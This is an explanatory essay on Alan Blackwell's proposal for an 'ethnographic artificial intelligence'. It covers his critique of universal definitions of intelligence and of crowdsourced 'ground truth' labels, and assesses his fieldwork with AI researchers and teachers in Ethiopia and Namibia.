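# Alan Blackwell's "Ethnographic artificial intelligence": the argument, the fieldwork and the criticism of AI hype

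## What is "ethnographic artificial intelligence", and where did the idea come from?

"Ethnographic artificial intelligence" is the title of a 2021 article in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* by Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, and his name for the research programme he proposes there. In the abstract, Blackwell says that people seldom do artificial intelligence (AI) research ethnographically, although the field has a distinctive culture. According to him, members of that culture assume that they can define "general intelligence" and test it against a universal standard, probably a mathematical one. He wants to question those assumptions through fieldwork alongside computer scientists and educators in several countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

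In Blackwell's programme, people do the fieldwork, and AI is what they study and try to rethink. The title is easy to misread, because "ethnographic AI" would also be a fair name for the software some social scientists use to sort their interview transcripts and field notes.

Ethnography is the study of how a group lives and thinks, done by spending time with its members and taking their own accounts seriously. The ethnographer watches people at work, joins in where possible, talks with them at length, and notes both what they say and what they take for granted. Anthropologists became known for using the method far from home, but it also works on a hospital ward or in a software company. In *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024), a group of anthropologists who study data and AI welcome the growing number of calls for ethnography in their area, but warn that the results may be distorted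 if researchers borrow the method without its particular ways of engaging with a field site.

General intelligence is the supposed single capacity to handle any mental task. Believers think that playing chess and settling a family quarrel draw on the same capacity, and that a person or a machine can have more or less of it. Definitions of AI often rely on a weaker form of this belief. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns, 2026), an entry in an encyclopedia of anthropology, defines AI as machines simulating human intelligence, which helps only readers who already know what human intelligence is.

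Blackwell's abstract places the belief within an "engineering imaginary". The phrase is close to the social science term "sociotechnical imaginary", which means a picture, shared within a society, of what technology is for and what future it should bring. The term doesn't imply that the picture is false. But people who share it rarely feel any need to argue for it, so an outsider doing fieldwork might learn something by asking them about it.

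Most current AI rests on machine learning, which means building software by fitting a statistical model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples are called training data, and the descriptions people attach to them are called labels. A firm that wants software to rank job applicants might collect old applications, mark the ones that led to a job, and fit a model that reproduces the pattern. Royer (2020), in *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI*, recounts that Amazon tried something like this. The old CVs reflected an industry full of men, and the tool came to favour male candidates, though no engineer had set out to exclude women. The data had carried the habits of one particular group of people into the tool. Ethnographers have a reason to be interested in machine learning because people choose the examples and write the labels.

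### An AI engineer among anthropologists

Blackwell came to the idea as an AI engineer. His University of Cambridge biography dates his work on programming languages to 1983 and his AI research to 1985. He trained as an engineer in New Zealand and added a second major in philosophy and comparative religion before taking a research degree in AI. In *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (2025), he recalls that his supervisor had just come home from twelve years at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a suitcase of technical memos funded by the American military's research agency. Blackwell says that he understood AI as a reflection of American ideals, and that he had accidentally become the first AI engineer in a country with no clear use for one. He wrote this with hindsight, four years after the article, but meeting AI as an import is a plausible source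 of his later question.

Blackwell moved to Britain and worked in industry under the job title "artificial intelligence engineer". At the consultancy Cambridge Consultants, he designed an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules based on specialists' knowledge, to help London Underground respond to emergencies. He believes it is still running. He returned to university because he was frustrated that engineers did not understand their users and customers, which he had concluded was the main obstacle to selling AI products. His doctorate took him into psychology and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. He is now Professor of Interdisciplinary Design in Cambridge's computer science department.

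Ethnography is an ordinary tool in human–computer interaction, and Blackwell had used it long before he applied it to AI. His annotated publication list includes a 2004 study of how households program their appliances, titled "The Fuzzy Felt Ethnography", and a 2016 ethnographic study of older community musicians. In work of that kind, researchers observe users. In 2021, Blackwell proposed studying the people who build AI and those who teach the mathematics behind it in the same way.

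Blackwell also credits three anthropologists, all former members of his Cambridge college, Darwin: James Leach, Lee Wilson and Amiria Salmond. He and Leach developed the "Blackwell Leach Process", a way of running design workshops for people from different disciplines. It came out of a publicly funded project on social property, and Blackwell wrote it up in 2006. He and Wilson spent two years studying whether mixed teams produce more innovation, for NESTA, a British body that funds innovation. He says that Wilson's theoretical concerns drove one of the resulting papers. Leach and Wilson then edited a 2014 book on the politics of design across cultures, to which Blackwell contributed a chapter about the social side of software design. His publication list shows no joint paper with Salmond, so she presumably influenced him through her writing and conversation. None of this earlier work was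 about AI in Africa, but it gave him some fifteen years' practice in working with people who ask where a technical idea comes from and whom it suits.

### From a Cambridge workshop to Ethiopia

The immediate origin was a series of workshops called "Science in the Forest, Science in the Past", started by Geoffrey Lloyd, a historian of ancient science and philosophy and a former Master of Darwin College, and the anthropologist Aparecida Vilaça. By then Blackwell had been arguing with Lloyd's ideas for years. In 2008 he reviewed Lloyd's *Cognitive Variations*, a book on how far human minds are alike, and in 2010 he wrote a paper for a special issue about it. The paper used cases from human–computer interaction to show how engineers wish to treat users as standardised components. Its title already included the word "universalism", meaning the assumption that a concept is the same for all people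 and can be judged by one standard. Blackwell's complaint is therefore older than the current enthusiasm for machine learning, but the fieldwork was new.

In the title of the "Science in the Forest, Science in the Past" workshops, "forest" stands for the knowledge of living indigenous peoples and "past" for ancient science. Lloyd and Vilaça (2020) collected papers by anthropologists, historians, philosophers and AI researchers under the same title. Lloyd's standing questions were whether people with very different concepts can translate one another, and whether they are talking about the same reality when they do. Blackwell's essay for the first workshop in 2017, *Objective Functions*, applied those questions to big data, machine learning and AI. He presented the paper that became "Ethnographic artificial intelligence" at the second workshop, held at Cambridge's Needham Research Institute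 in June 2019. He also wrote *Conversations With, Among, and About Machines* (Blackwell, 2026) for the fifth workshop this May.

Blackwell had planned to spend the sabbatical year between the workshop and the printed article on one question. In *Inventing Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, a 2022 piece for his college's alumni magazine, he explains that he had begun to wonder why so much AI development, and so much criticism of AI, concentrates on the problems of people in wealthy countries. He started to ask what AI would look like if people in Africa invented it. His point about criticism implies that a European ethics panel worried about European welfare software is as local in its focus as the engineers who build it.

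Blackwell also had contacts in Africa. He helped to run Cambridge Global Challenges, a university initiative aimed at the poorer half of the world's population, and projects in particular countries grew out of acquaintances he had made there. The plan included teachers because machine learning depends on probability and information theory, and Blackwell points out that schools hardly teach the relevant parts of either, in the West or in Africa. Some curriculum will have to be written almost from scratch, and he asks why it should always come from the West. His wife Helen Arnold, a high school mathematics teacher with experience of educational research, joined the work in the two countries he reached.

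A University of Cambridge notice from April 2020 gives a longer original list of Ethiopia, Namibia, Uganda "and elsewhere", and describes Blackwell as starting from the thought that AI research had become deep but narrow. He worked in Ethiopia from October to December 2019, then spent January and February in New Zealand, exploring Māori and Pacific interpretations of AI with elders, artists and other thinkers. According to the university notice, the pandemic made the Namibian project impossible, but in his later account Blackwell completed a month there before lockdown. The later account must be right, at least for the part of the project that took place, because he and five colleagues published papers about that fieldwork. In total, he spent about three months in the field in Africa, across two countries. Anthropologists often spend a year or more in a single place, and the warning in *Key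 points for an ethnography of AI* applies quite strongly here.

The article appeared in a special issue on "Artificial Intelligence and its Discontents". Shunryu Colin Garvey, then a fellow at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, issued the call for papers in October 2019, just as the Ethiopian work was starting (Garvey, 2019). He was especially keen to hear from people who had lived through earlier AI booms, "whether as programmer or the programmed", as Blackwell had. The double issue was out by 15 March 2021, when McCarty (2021) sent its contents to a digital humanities mailing list under the title *AI and its Discontents*. Garvey's *Introducing "AI & its Discontents"* lists ten articles, on subjects from the early AI critic Joseph Weizenbaum to doctors' resistance to medical software. Blackwell's comes last, directly after Rachel Adams's "Can artificial intelligence be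 decolonized?", and he thanks Adams in a note for suggesting one of his comparisons.

This produced a slightly confusing order of publication. The paper from the 2019 workshop appeared in Garvey's issue. The workshop's own special issue, the next number of the same journal, carried the sequel, "Inventing artificial intelligence in Ethiopia", which Blackwell wrote with Addisu Damena and Tesfa Tegegne of Bahir Dar University. McCarty, Lloyd and Vilaça later collected the workshop papers in a second *Science in the Forest, Science in the Past* volume. "Ethnographic artificial intelligence" is therefore a plan, which Blackwell describes as the agenda for a year he expected to spend mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. The pandemic had already cut that year short by the time the paper was in print. Only the later papers report what Ethiopian or Namibian colleagues told him.

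### Forsythe, Agre and the wish to build something

The best-known earlier ethnographer of AI researchers is Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who worked among American builders of expert systems. Govia, in *Coproduction, Ethics and AI*, describes Forsythe's work of the early 1990s as an ethnographic account of how a scientific community in AI makes knowledge. Blackwell does not cite Forsythe in the article, but comparing the two shows what his plan adds. Forsythe studied people near the centre of the field, while Blackwell went to researchers and teachers outside the rich countries, whom the field mostly expects to adopt its products. The Ethiopian project also had practical aims. It set out to improve the teaching of statistics with more accessible programming tools for probability, and to address the shortage of language-processing resources for Amharic, one of the country's main languages.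 A good description could be enough for an ethnographer in Forsythe's position, but Blackwell's programme also aims to change how people build things.

The precedent for that ambition is Philip Agre, whom Blackwell does cite. Agre was a student at the MIT AI laboratory in the 1980s, around the time Blackwell was learning the same style of work in New Zealand. According to Blackwell's 2025 essay, Agre became uneasy about the names that programmers give to parts of their code. A routine that picks the next item from a list runs the same way whether its author names it "decide" or "r7", but the name "decide" lets the author publish a paper about a program that decides. Agre thought that much of AI's daily work went like this, with researchers using labels in their code to support philosophical claims they could not justify.

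Agre's remedy was a "critical technical practice", in which the people who build AI systems learn enough philosophy and social theory to notice when they are making such claims. He also held that philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they were building it. To study how action depends on the situation at hand, he and David Chapman built programs that played video games. Blackwell admits that he was probably among the dilettante engineers Agre had in mind. He later placed his own work in Agre's tradition of critical technical practice, which *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge* (Blackwell, 2024) describes as exploring AI by using and building AI tools.

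Ethnographic AI extends this practice beyond Western culture. Agre wanted engineers to examine their own vocabulary with help from the humanities, but those humanities were largely Western too. An engineer in Bahir Dar or a teacher in the Kalahari may have words for learning, chance or cleverness that don't match the English ones, and these differences can expose assumptions that European philosophy leaves unexamined. We need to look at the fieldwork to see whether this happens in practice.

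Blackwell recognises part of this difficulty in the 2025 essay, where he doubts that one person can really be both maker and critic and suggests collaboration as a way round it. He adds that collaboration can go wrong when one side merely serves the other, and that it may then become extractive, taking knowledge from people and giving little back. A Cambridge professor who visits Africa for new ideas about AI runs that risk. The later papers have co-authors from Ethiopia and Namibia, which is some protection, but co-authorship does not show who chose the questions, and Blackwell posed the first one, about what AI would look like if Africans invented it.

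## Why does Blackwell deny that intelligence has one universal standard?

Asking what AI would look like if Africans had invented it only makes sense if AI could have turned out differently. Many engineers would doubt that. Bridges obey the same physics in Cambridge and in Kampala, and if intelligence works the same way, it hardly matters where AI was invented. So Blackwell needs a reason to think intelligence is different. According to the later summary he wrote with his Ethiopian colleagues, he began with two old performances that had people hidden inside them.

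### The chess player and the ancestors

In the eighteenth century Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court, showed audiences a machine that seemed to play expert chess and became famous as the Mechanical Turk. A figure in Turkish dress sat at a cabinet full of clockwork, and a strong human player hid inside. Von Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to convince audiences that nobody was there. Blackwell explains in a note that the doors opened one at a time while the player slid across to the other side, much like the assistant in a magician's sawing trick.

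The other performance comes from Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart* (1958), about the Igbo of what is now south-eastern Nigeria. When the clan has a serious dispute to settle, nine egwugwu, masked figures who embody the ancestors, hear the case. In one scene they rule on a quarrel between a violent husband and his wife's family. The women watching might notice that one of the egwugwu walks just like Okonkwo, the novel's hero, and that Okonkwo is missing from his usual seat among the elders, but if they do, they keep it to themselves. Blackwell thanks Rachel Adams for this comparison, which she planned to develop in her own book.

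Blackwell treats both as a kind of theatre, in which people take a human ability and present it in an impressive costume. Each audience sees an ability it respects. For von Kempelen's spectators that was skill at chess, and for Achebe's villagers it was the authority of the ancestors. Blackwell sees no reason to give the European imagination priority over the West African one. In his view, current AI continues the practice on an industrial scale, by collecting human judgements as data and presenting them as the work of a machine. If the ability on display depends on what the audience admires, then a definition of intelligence will reflect where it was written.

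The two shows differ in what it means to expose the hidden person, and the difference matters for AI. Anyone who caught the chess player moving behind the doors would have exposed a fraud. In Achebe's novel, a Christian convert who tears off an egwugwu's mask in public commits one of the worst crimes the clan recognises, although many of those present must know that a man is underneath. It isn't obvious whether chatbot users are more like an audience that wants to find the hidden person or one that has good reasons to leave the mask on.

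The argument is weakest in its final step, from costumes to definitions of intelligence. A believer in general intelligence can accept everything Blackwell says about theatre and reply that the chess player and the judge both rely on the same memory, foresight and grasp of other people's intentions. Psychologists usually find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Two well-chosen examples can show that societies differ in which abilities they put on stage, but not whether one capacity lies behind all of them. The examples also tell us little about the rest of Africa, as Blackwell conceded once he was in Ethiopia and saw that he had treated the continent as one place.

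### Forty-five in Yoruba

Blackwell's other African example comes closer to the "universal (probably mathematical)" standard that he wanted to question, because it concerns arithmetic. He took it from *Science and an African Logic* (2001) by Helen Verran, who had taught in Nigeria. English builds the number 45 by addition, as four tens and a five. Yoruba, a language of south-western Nigeria, reaches it by subtracting from a multiple of twenty:

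45 = (3 × 20) − 10 − 5

Suppose a Yoruba speaker wants to double 45. Doubling each part gives six twenties, less twenty, less ten. That leaves five twenties less ten, which is how Yoruba expresses 90. An English speaker gets eight tens and ten ones, and has to carry. The two speakers find different sums easy, and a test that rewarded working in tens would favour the English speaker.

Verran thought that the difference went deeper than vocabulary. English speakers tend to think of a number as a collection of ones, while Yoruba speakers start from a whole and break it into parts. She had first concluded that logic and mathematics are relative to culture, but in the book she gives that up for the view that numbers everywhere depend on what people do with them. Blackwell claims only that basic arithmetic may be different, or even more effective, in a language such as Yoruba. The example supports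 him on methods and habits of thought, but it doesn't support the idea that the answers will differ too.

### How opinions become "ground truth"

Blackwell had already made a more technical version of the case in *Objective Functions*. An objective function is the quantity that a learning system maximises or minimises during training. For a program that plays Go, it might be the final score. Blackwell describes it as a master specification, since it fixes the goals by which the system selects its actions. When a system learns from labelled examples, the simplest kind of objective function is a total error:

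total error = the sum, over all the examples, of the gap between the model's answer and the label

Training adjusts the model until this total is as small as possible. The formula contains only answers and labels, and nothing about the world outside the data. If the people who wrote the labels all made the same mistake, a model that copies the mistake gets a perfect score.

Engineers call the labels "ground truth". Blackwell's draft for the first workshop, *Objective Functions, Deep Learning and Random Forests* (2017), explains the idea with a walk in the New Zealand bush. A lost walker climbs a ridge, sees only as far as the next ridge, and can't tell where the highest peak is. A learning system searches for its best model in much the same way, trying one small change after another. The labels are like a map that the walker, only pretending to be lost, checks at every ridge.

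The vocabulary makes this sound grander than it is. As a technical term, "objective" means a goal, like the destination in a car's navigation system, but outsiders can easily take it to mean "impartial". Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into categories, sounds as if it involves logic, but its name comes from a nineteenth-century curve for population growth. Blackwell says that any expert would explain this if pressed, but that mathematicians seldom need to among themselves. He also emphasizes the origins of regression in Francis Galton's work on heredity and in eugenics. This seems less important, because astronomers were fitting curves to data well before Galton, and a method with a shameful history can still give correct results.

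Who writes the labels matters more. Often they are people who earn pennies per item through an online marketplace. Amazon named its marketplace Mechanical Turk, after von Kempelen's machine, and the workers are known as Turkers. Their names stay secret, and Blackwell thinks this is the whole point, because nobody selling an artificially intelligent product wants to attribute it to low-paid pieceworkers. He argues that if the finished system seems human, it is because its answers came from humans. He calls the AI industry a "subjectivity factory", which takes in people's judgements, replays them through machines and claims they are objective.

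Blackwell once met a researcher who had trained a system to sort photographs of people into male and female, using labels from crowdworkers. The researcher was pleased with its accuracy and suggested that it could serve as an independent assessment of gender. But accuracy here meant agreement with the crowdworkers, so the system's assessments depended on their judgments. Emotion is even harder to classify. Labellers often can't tell whether a person in a photograph is happy, and neither can the person, so researchers hire actors to look clearly happy or measure serotonin in the blood. Both methods replace the original question with one that has a clearer answer. Blackwell's most serious example is a system for identifying criminals. If its makers treat arrests as ground truth, and the police arrest more people with dark skin, the system will recommend arresting people with dark skin.

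That last case is hypothetical, but there are real ones. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) recounts what the researcher Kate Crawford found in ImageNet, the collection of over 14 million labelled images that made the 2012 deep learning breakthrough possible. Its "person" category had 2,833 subcategories. The labels for a young man drinking beer included "alcoholic" and "boozer", and a smiling woman in a bikini was labelled a "slattern", among other things. Such labels record moral opinions, and a model that learns to reproduce them will score well.

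Some of this comes from poor design, which researchers can fix. Blackwell's *Publications* lists a 2019 study he wrote with Sian Gooding and others on how to label difficult words. People were more consistent when they compared words with one another than when they had to decide whether each word was complex.

Even consistent labels leave things out. If three out of five people label a face "happy", a common practice is to record "happy" and discard the disagreement and everyone's reasons. Schmer-Galunder compares this loss to German scientific forestry in the eighteenth century. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth, and timber production rose. It became clear only after several generations that the soil was damaged and the trees were vulnerable to storms and disease. Timber production was an excellent objective function on its own terms, but it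 didn't account for moss, birds or leaf litter. The comparison shows how a system can keep improving on its chosen measure while something nobody measured gets worse, though it can't prove that AI will end the same way.

### Who gets the credit?

Blackwell also makes a moral complaint about plagiarism. He once asked Google why Juliet dies, and got back the explanation that she sees Romeo dead and guesses from the empty vial that he has drunk poison. Somebody had written that explanation, probably for a school study guide, though an observer from fifty years earlier might have thought the result magical. If a Google employee had claimed the text as their own work, that would have been plagiarism. Blackwell doesn't accuse the search engine of this, because Google openly presents it as an index of other people's pages.

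Blackwell is more suspicious of software that generates text. When he typed "It is a tr", Google offered the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* without mentioning Jane Austen. When he typed "How may I", it offered "assist you", which takes credit from nobody, since thousands of people have written that. Most generated text falls between these two cases, and Blackwell's argument gives no rule for deciding when it takes credit from an author. He says a computer that produces music by deep learning is no more intelligent than a television showing a Beethoven concert from the Albert Hall, because the orchestra still exists and is playing elsewhere.

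Labellers have a different grievance, which *Pride and Prejudice* doesn't illustrate very well. They seem more like underpaid ghostwriters than victims of theft. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) contrasts AI with ordinary tools such as Photoshop. Adobe's programmers get paid and credited for Photoshop, as do designers for the pictures they make with it. AI adds a third party, the labeller, who has no place in this arrangement. Labellers do get paid, but the Social Science Research Council puts the rate below $2 an hour for workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

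In 2021 Blackwell and three colleagues gave conference papers that they had "self-plagiarised" with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained further on their own academic writing. By 2024 he was as concerned about permission as about credit. He and Zoe Swenson-Wright accused editing companies of stealing unpublished research to train AI, and argued that publishers and editing firms must get authors' informed consent.

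The charge fits the models of 2025 and 2026 better in some ways than it fitted those of 2017, and worse in others. Developers still begin by training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and most of the writers were neither credited nor asked for permission. The literary scholar Ted Underwood makes the related point that recent progress came from models learning to imitate vast collections of texts and images, not from researchers first discovering a core of intelligence from which all the skills followed. Developers also pay people to write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, which is a form of labelling.

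Many developers then add a stage that Blackwell's account doesn't cover well. The model attempts problems in programming or mathematics, and a separate program checks the results, so no labeller has to supply the answer. Blackwell does describe something similar, game-playing systems that improve by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. But this stage strains the comparison with the television, because a model that finds a proof nobody had written before isn't relaying existing work the way a television relays an orchestra's performance.

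Nobody can have plagiarised a proof like that as a whole, but it may rest on years of earlier work by mathematicians, who could fairly object if the announcement left them out. Blackwell's complaint about credit can therefore be valid even in a case where his account of AI as replay is wrong.

### Standards that hold everywhere

Computer-checked proofs also weaken Blackwell's case against a universal standard. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules. This mathematical standard is universal, because mathematicians in Addis Ababa and Boston will get the same result even if they hold different beliefs about ancestors.

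Blackwell can grant this and keep most of his position. A checked proof is valid everywhere, but people somewhere had to decide to treat proving theorems as a mark of intelligence. In Achebe's village, the ability that counted was settling quarrels wisely, and no proof checker could tell the villagers whether the egwugwu had done so. The argument is now only about a word, as an engineer might object, because the machine can prove the theorem whatever anyone calls it. But the word affects which abilities researchers try to build and what they conclude about people who lack them.

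Chess and theorems are at least specialised skills. A more ambitious attempt at a general standard comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, whose 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" Blackwell cites. Chollet argues that skill at any one task is a poor measure, because a developer can buy it with enough data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, his measure is:

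intelligence = the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the system had to go beyond what it had already encountered. A system scores highly if it masters something unfamiliar after little practice. Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI series, therefore use novel puzzles that need no language and little schooling. In the latest, ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. It would be hard to explain a high score on this test by saying that the system was repeating crowdworkers' opinions.

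Still, somebody has to choose the range of tasks in Chollet's formula. He openly measures intelligence by reference to human abilities and doesn't claim to rank all possible minds on one scale, so he and Blackwell disagree only about whether "human" is specific enough. The puzzles assume some basic knowledge of objects, counting and geometry, which Chollet takes to be shared by all people. Fieldworkers could check that by giving ARC-AGI-3 to adults who have never played a video game. If these adults did as well as people who grew up with screens, the standard would hold more widely than Blackwell's argument suggests. If they did badly, the researchers would have to decide, without help from the formula, whether they had measured intelligence or familiarity with games.

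AI researchers don't agree on a standard either. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart classify definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and find that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. This gives Blackwell some support, but one definition could still be right even if people disagree about it. Disagreement within a single culture is also hard to explain with a theory that traces definitions to cultures.

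Better machines are unlikely to change Blackwell's mind. By 2024 he accepted that recent advances had "largely met" the challenge posed by Alan Turing, who had proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. But he had never trusted the test, and in *Objective Functions* he remarks that if it is a competition, the easiest way to win is to make humans more stupid. That is a fair criticism of the test, but Blackwell still has to explain what would count against his own view. The engineers' claim that a proof or a puzzle score means the same thing everywhere is compatible with his claim that particular people chose the proofs and the puzzles. He also claims that people in other places would choose differently, and whether he is right depends on what those people say when asked.

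## What did the fieldwork in Ethiopia and Namibia find?

Blackwell did three months of fieldwork, two in Ethiopia and one in Namibia. Blackwell (2020) reports spending six weeks at Bahir Dar University, where he met another white person only once. He talked with students and researchers there and worked with senior high school students at the city's science and engineering centre. His stay in Namibia probably lasted less than a month. In a post of 2 March on the University of Cambridge website, he wrote as if it had barely begun or not yet started, and by 7 April he had announced that the project was suspended. The University of Cambridge explained that Namibia had declared a state of emergency, and the Foreign Office was advising British travellers to come home.

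Blackwell, Damena and Tegegne wrote "Inventing artificial intelligence in Ethiopia" from the field and begin with an apology. The "most embarrassing error" of the original plan was to assume that Africa would provide a single frame of reference, so that observations about the Igbo and Yoruba could guide work in Bahir Dar. They write that most of the argument may still be relevant to AI research in Nigeria, but that they have to discard it for Ethiopia. They admit that Africa had served as a rhetorical device to give a Cambridge engineer some distance from the supposedly universal outlook of Western computer science.

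Bahir Dar is the capital of the Amhara region, where Christian scholars have for centuries recorded their learning in Ge'ez, a classical language whose script Amharic speakers still use. Ethiopia's emperors traced their descent from the tribe of Judah, and much of the national symbolism is biblical. Ethiopians also take pride in never having been colonised, despite an Italian occupation, and tend to resist any analysis that groups them with postcolonial Africa. A visitor who arrived already planning to criticise AI as colonialism would have had to rethink that too.

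The apology withdraws the Nigerian examples only as a guide to Ethiopia, so the authors now need evidence from Ethiopia itself. They keep the general claim that an artificial intelligence reflects what its makers respect, and near the end of the paper they use the chess player and the egwugwu again as evidence for it. Blackwell is still interested in working in Nigeria, and in May 2026 described provisional plans to work with philosophers and artists at a Yorùbá-speaking cultural organisation there.

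The paper's best candidate for an Ethiopian ancestor of AI is the Ge'ez calendar. Each month is named for the farm work due in it, so an AI researcher can see the calendar as a model that people inferred from observation and use to guide action. That description fits, but it would also fit most farming calendars, and it is an AI researcher's description rather than a farmer's or a monk's.

### Amharic and the English benchmark

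The AI group at Bahir Dar works mostly on language, including speech recognition, speech synthesis and question answering. Literacy in the region is low, and the researchers want people who can't read to be able to use a phone to ask about health, money or farming.

Their main technical difficulty is that Amharic is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text or speech for training models. DeWitt Prat (2024) says that many African languages lack large bodies of digital text, annotated recordings, standardised writing systems, and the parallel texts that translation software learns from. Amharic has a script and a long literature, but it is short of digital and annotated material. The group has to rebuild each part of a language system, from grammar to pronunciation, with much smaller data sets than researchers working on English had.

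The group then judges its work by how close it comes to results already achieved in English. Suppose an American laboratory trains a speech recogniser on an enormous collection of English and publishes the method, and a student in Bahir Dar applies it to a small collection of Amharic. The Amharic version will almost certainly make more mistakes. Even if the student closes the gap, the work will still count at prestigious journals as a repetition of an old result in a new language. Companies such as Google are even further ahead, because their customers supply data that no university has in any language.

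One talented student told the researchers that "you can choose either to solve local problems, or to do research". She wanted to do the first, and expected to do it unpaid, in her spare time from a salaried job as a software developer. Local hospitals couldn't understand why academics took so little interest in local problems, and saw this as a failing of African countries. Blackwell and his co-authors reply that universities everywhere have this failing. A University of Cambridge post from the project describes Mahlet Woreta, a lecturer at Bahir Dar who grew up in a rural community and built a text-message system connecting maternity hospitals with pregnant women in remote places. The system won a national competition but found no further backing.

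Blackwell, Damena and Tegegne think the student faces a false choice, and borrow an argument from Donald Stokes's book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it aims at practical use. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom and had no use in mind, while Thomas Edison wanted devices that worked. Louis Pasteur studied disease and fermentation because they were practical problems, and changed the understanding of microorganisms along the way. Blackwell and his colleagues think Ethiopian AI could do the same, but they have no example yet of a local problem in Bahir Dar that led to a new principle. They also concede that a researcher who redefines the questions of her field will find it hard to publish or get funding.

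This is the most convincing part of the Ethiopian study, but it supports only half of Blackwell's argument. A standard set elsewhere does seem to steer researchers away from the work they think most useful. But the researchers in Bahir Dar want Amharic speakers to have roughly what English speakers already have, and they don't seem to have a different idea of what it means for a machine to understand a question.

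Ethiopian AI has received more money and attention since 2019. In February 2026 the country's Artificial Intelligence Institute opened a research facility with Addis Ababa University and the United Nations Development Programme, according to UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (2026). *AI in Ethiopia* (2025), a report by the mobile phone industry's trade association, GSMA, highlights crowdsourcing data for small language models, which should suit a country with little computing power.

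Maternal health is still a popular application. Grand Challenges' *Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Conversational Agent for Women* describes a grant to Martha Yifiru and Dinksira Bekele of Addis Ababa University to build a smartphone assistant that answers questions in Amharic about pregnancy and childbirth. They plan to adapt an existing medical language model, which should require much less Amharic data than training one from scratch but makes them dependent on whoever built the model.

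None of this shows whether the gap between Amharic and English has narrowed, because Amharic systems could improve every year and still fall further behind. To find out, researchers would have to test systems on the same tasks in both languages over several years.

### A robot in Ethiopian dress

Dependence on foreign tools already bothered people in 2019. Research students built their systems with free software libraries from a few university groups and companies, and some suspected that the companies gave the software away to turn their own ideas into industry standards. Students in Cambridge could routinely use Amazon's computing services, but an Amazon representative told the researchers that the company was not "cleared" to operate in Ethiopia. A few Ethiopian researchers had bought the expensive processors needed for deep learning with grants or help from private benefactors. But they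 still used tools developed by richer laboratories, and were likely to end up following those laboratories' research.

Two stories came up repeatedly when students in Bahir Dar talked about what AI meant for their country. One was about Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. In 2018 Sophia travelled to Ethiopia in boxes, some of which went missing, and wore traditional Ethiopian dress to meet the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed. It spoke a few sentences of Amharic, using software by iCog Labs, a company in Addis Ababa. Blackwell and his co-authors regard the robot as little more than a moving doll. But Ethiopians seldom encounter Amharic in international settings, and some people found the performance deeply moving. The press emphasised that Amharic was Sophia's first language after English.

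The other story was about the "real Wakanda", named after the technologically advanced African kingdom in the film *Black Panther*. Mikal Kamil, an American record producer turned property developer, proposed to build a high-tech city at Tis Abay, a village near the Blue Nile falls. His promotional video reused architectural drawings from his earlier scheme for Compton, in Los Angeles, with the words "Jewel of Compton" edited out. Villagers held up signs to welcome him. Some Orthodox clergy suggested that the project might be the work of the devil, and that the developers might want to tag Ethiopians with microchips bearing the Mark of the Beast.

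Blackwell, Damena and Tegegne treat these episodes as sociotechnical imaginaries, shared pictures of what technology is for. They also discuss the Ethiopian thriller *Dertogada*, in which a NASA scientist comes home to build a secret laboratory under an island monastery that houses ancient books. All three stories are about national standing and who will bring technology to Ethiopia or bring it back. An Ethiopian conception of intelligence is much harder to find in them. The authors don't report how any Ethiopian defines intelligence or discuss an Amharic word for it. The closest they come is a television interview in which Kamil, the developer from Los Angeles, says that the emotional and spiritual intelligence of Ethiopians can correct the failings of AI.

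Two of the three stories also began abroad, one with a Hong Kong robot and the other with a Hollywood film. They were still Ethiopian stories in Bahir Dar, where students connected Wakanda with rumours of secret knowledge in the monasteries of Lake Tana. But their foreign origins make it difficult to separate a local imaginary of AI from the one that American engineers grew up with.

### Broad learning

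The work in Ethiopia led to a proposal for "broad learning", a deliberate contrast to deep learning. The authors based the contrast on an old distinction between search methods. A program looking for a way through a maze can follow one path to its end and go back only when it fails (depth-first search), or look at every available turning before going further along any of them (breadth-first search). The authors say that most of the world's AI researchers are following a single path together. They argue that somebody should try the others, and that a country with little data or computing power is a sensible place to start. They acknowledge that the comparison is rhetorical and that deep learning has no technical connection with depth-first search.

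In the proposal, a "broad" system draws on more cultures and is also built differently, with people as working parts of it. People mostly supply current systems with labels and other simple data, and aren't asked what the systems should be for. A broad system would send some questions to human workers, especially where a model trained on narrow data is likely to miss the social context. For example, a telephone service for farmers might answer routine questions about planting dates automatically, but pass a question about a disputed boundary to someone who knows the district. Engineers elsewhere already build "human-in-the-loop" systems of this kind. The authors want to take the idea further and expect Ethiopian traditions of collective action to suggest different designs from those of Silicon Valley, though they don't describe a particular tradition or the design it would lead to.

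They also explain why Ethiopian researchers might not want a system that includes people. People are less predictable than software, so the system would be harder to design and test. It would also be hard to compare with the well-cited work from America and Britain, where researchers tend to regard human help as cheating. This would further disadvantage a young researcher who already struggles to publish in Amharic.

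The authors treat low wages and high unemployment only as an advantage, which should make it economical to employ people inside Ethiopian systems. But low wages are also why companies can afford the pieceworkers whose treatment Blackwell condemns. Broad learning is supposed to differ because the workers would deliberate and get recognition, but the authors don't say what the workers would earn or who would own the result. Without those details, an investor could present something very like Amazon's Mechanical Turk as broad learning.

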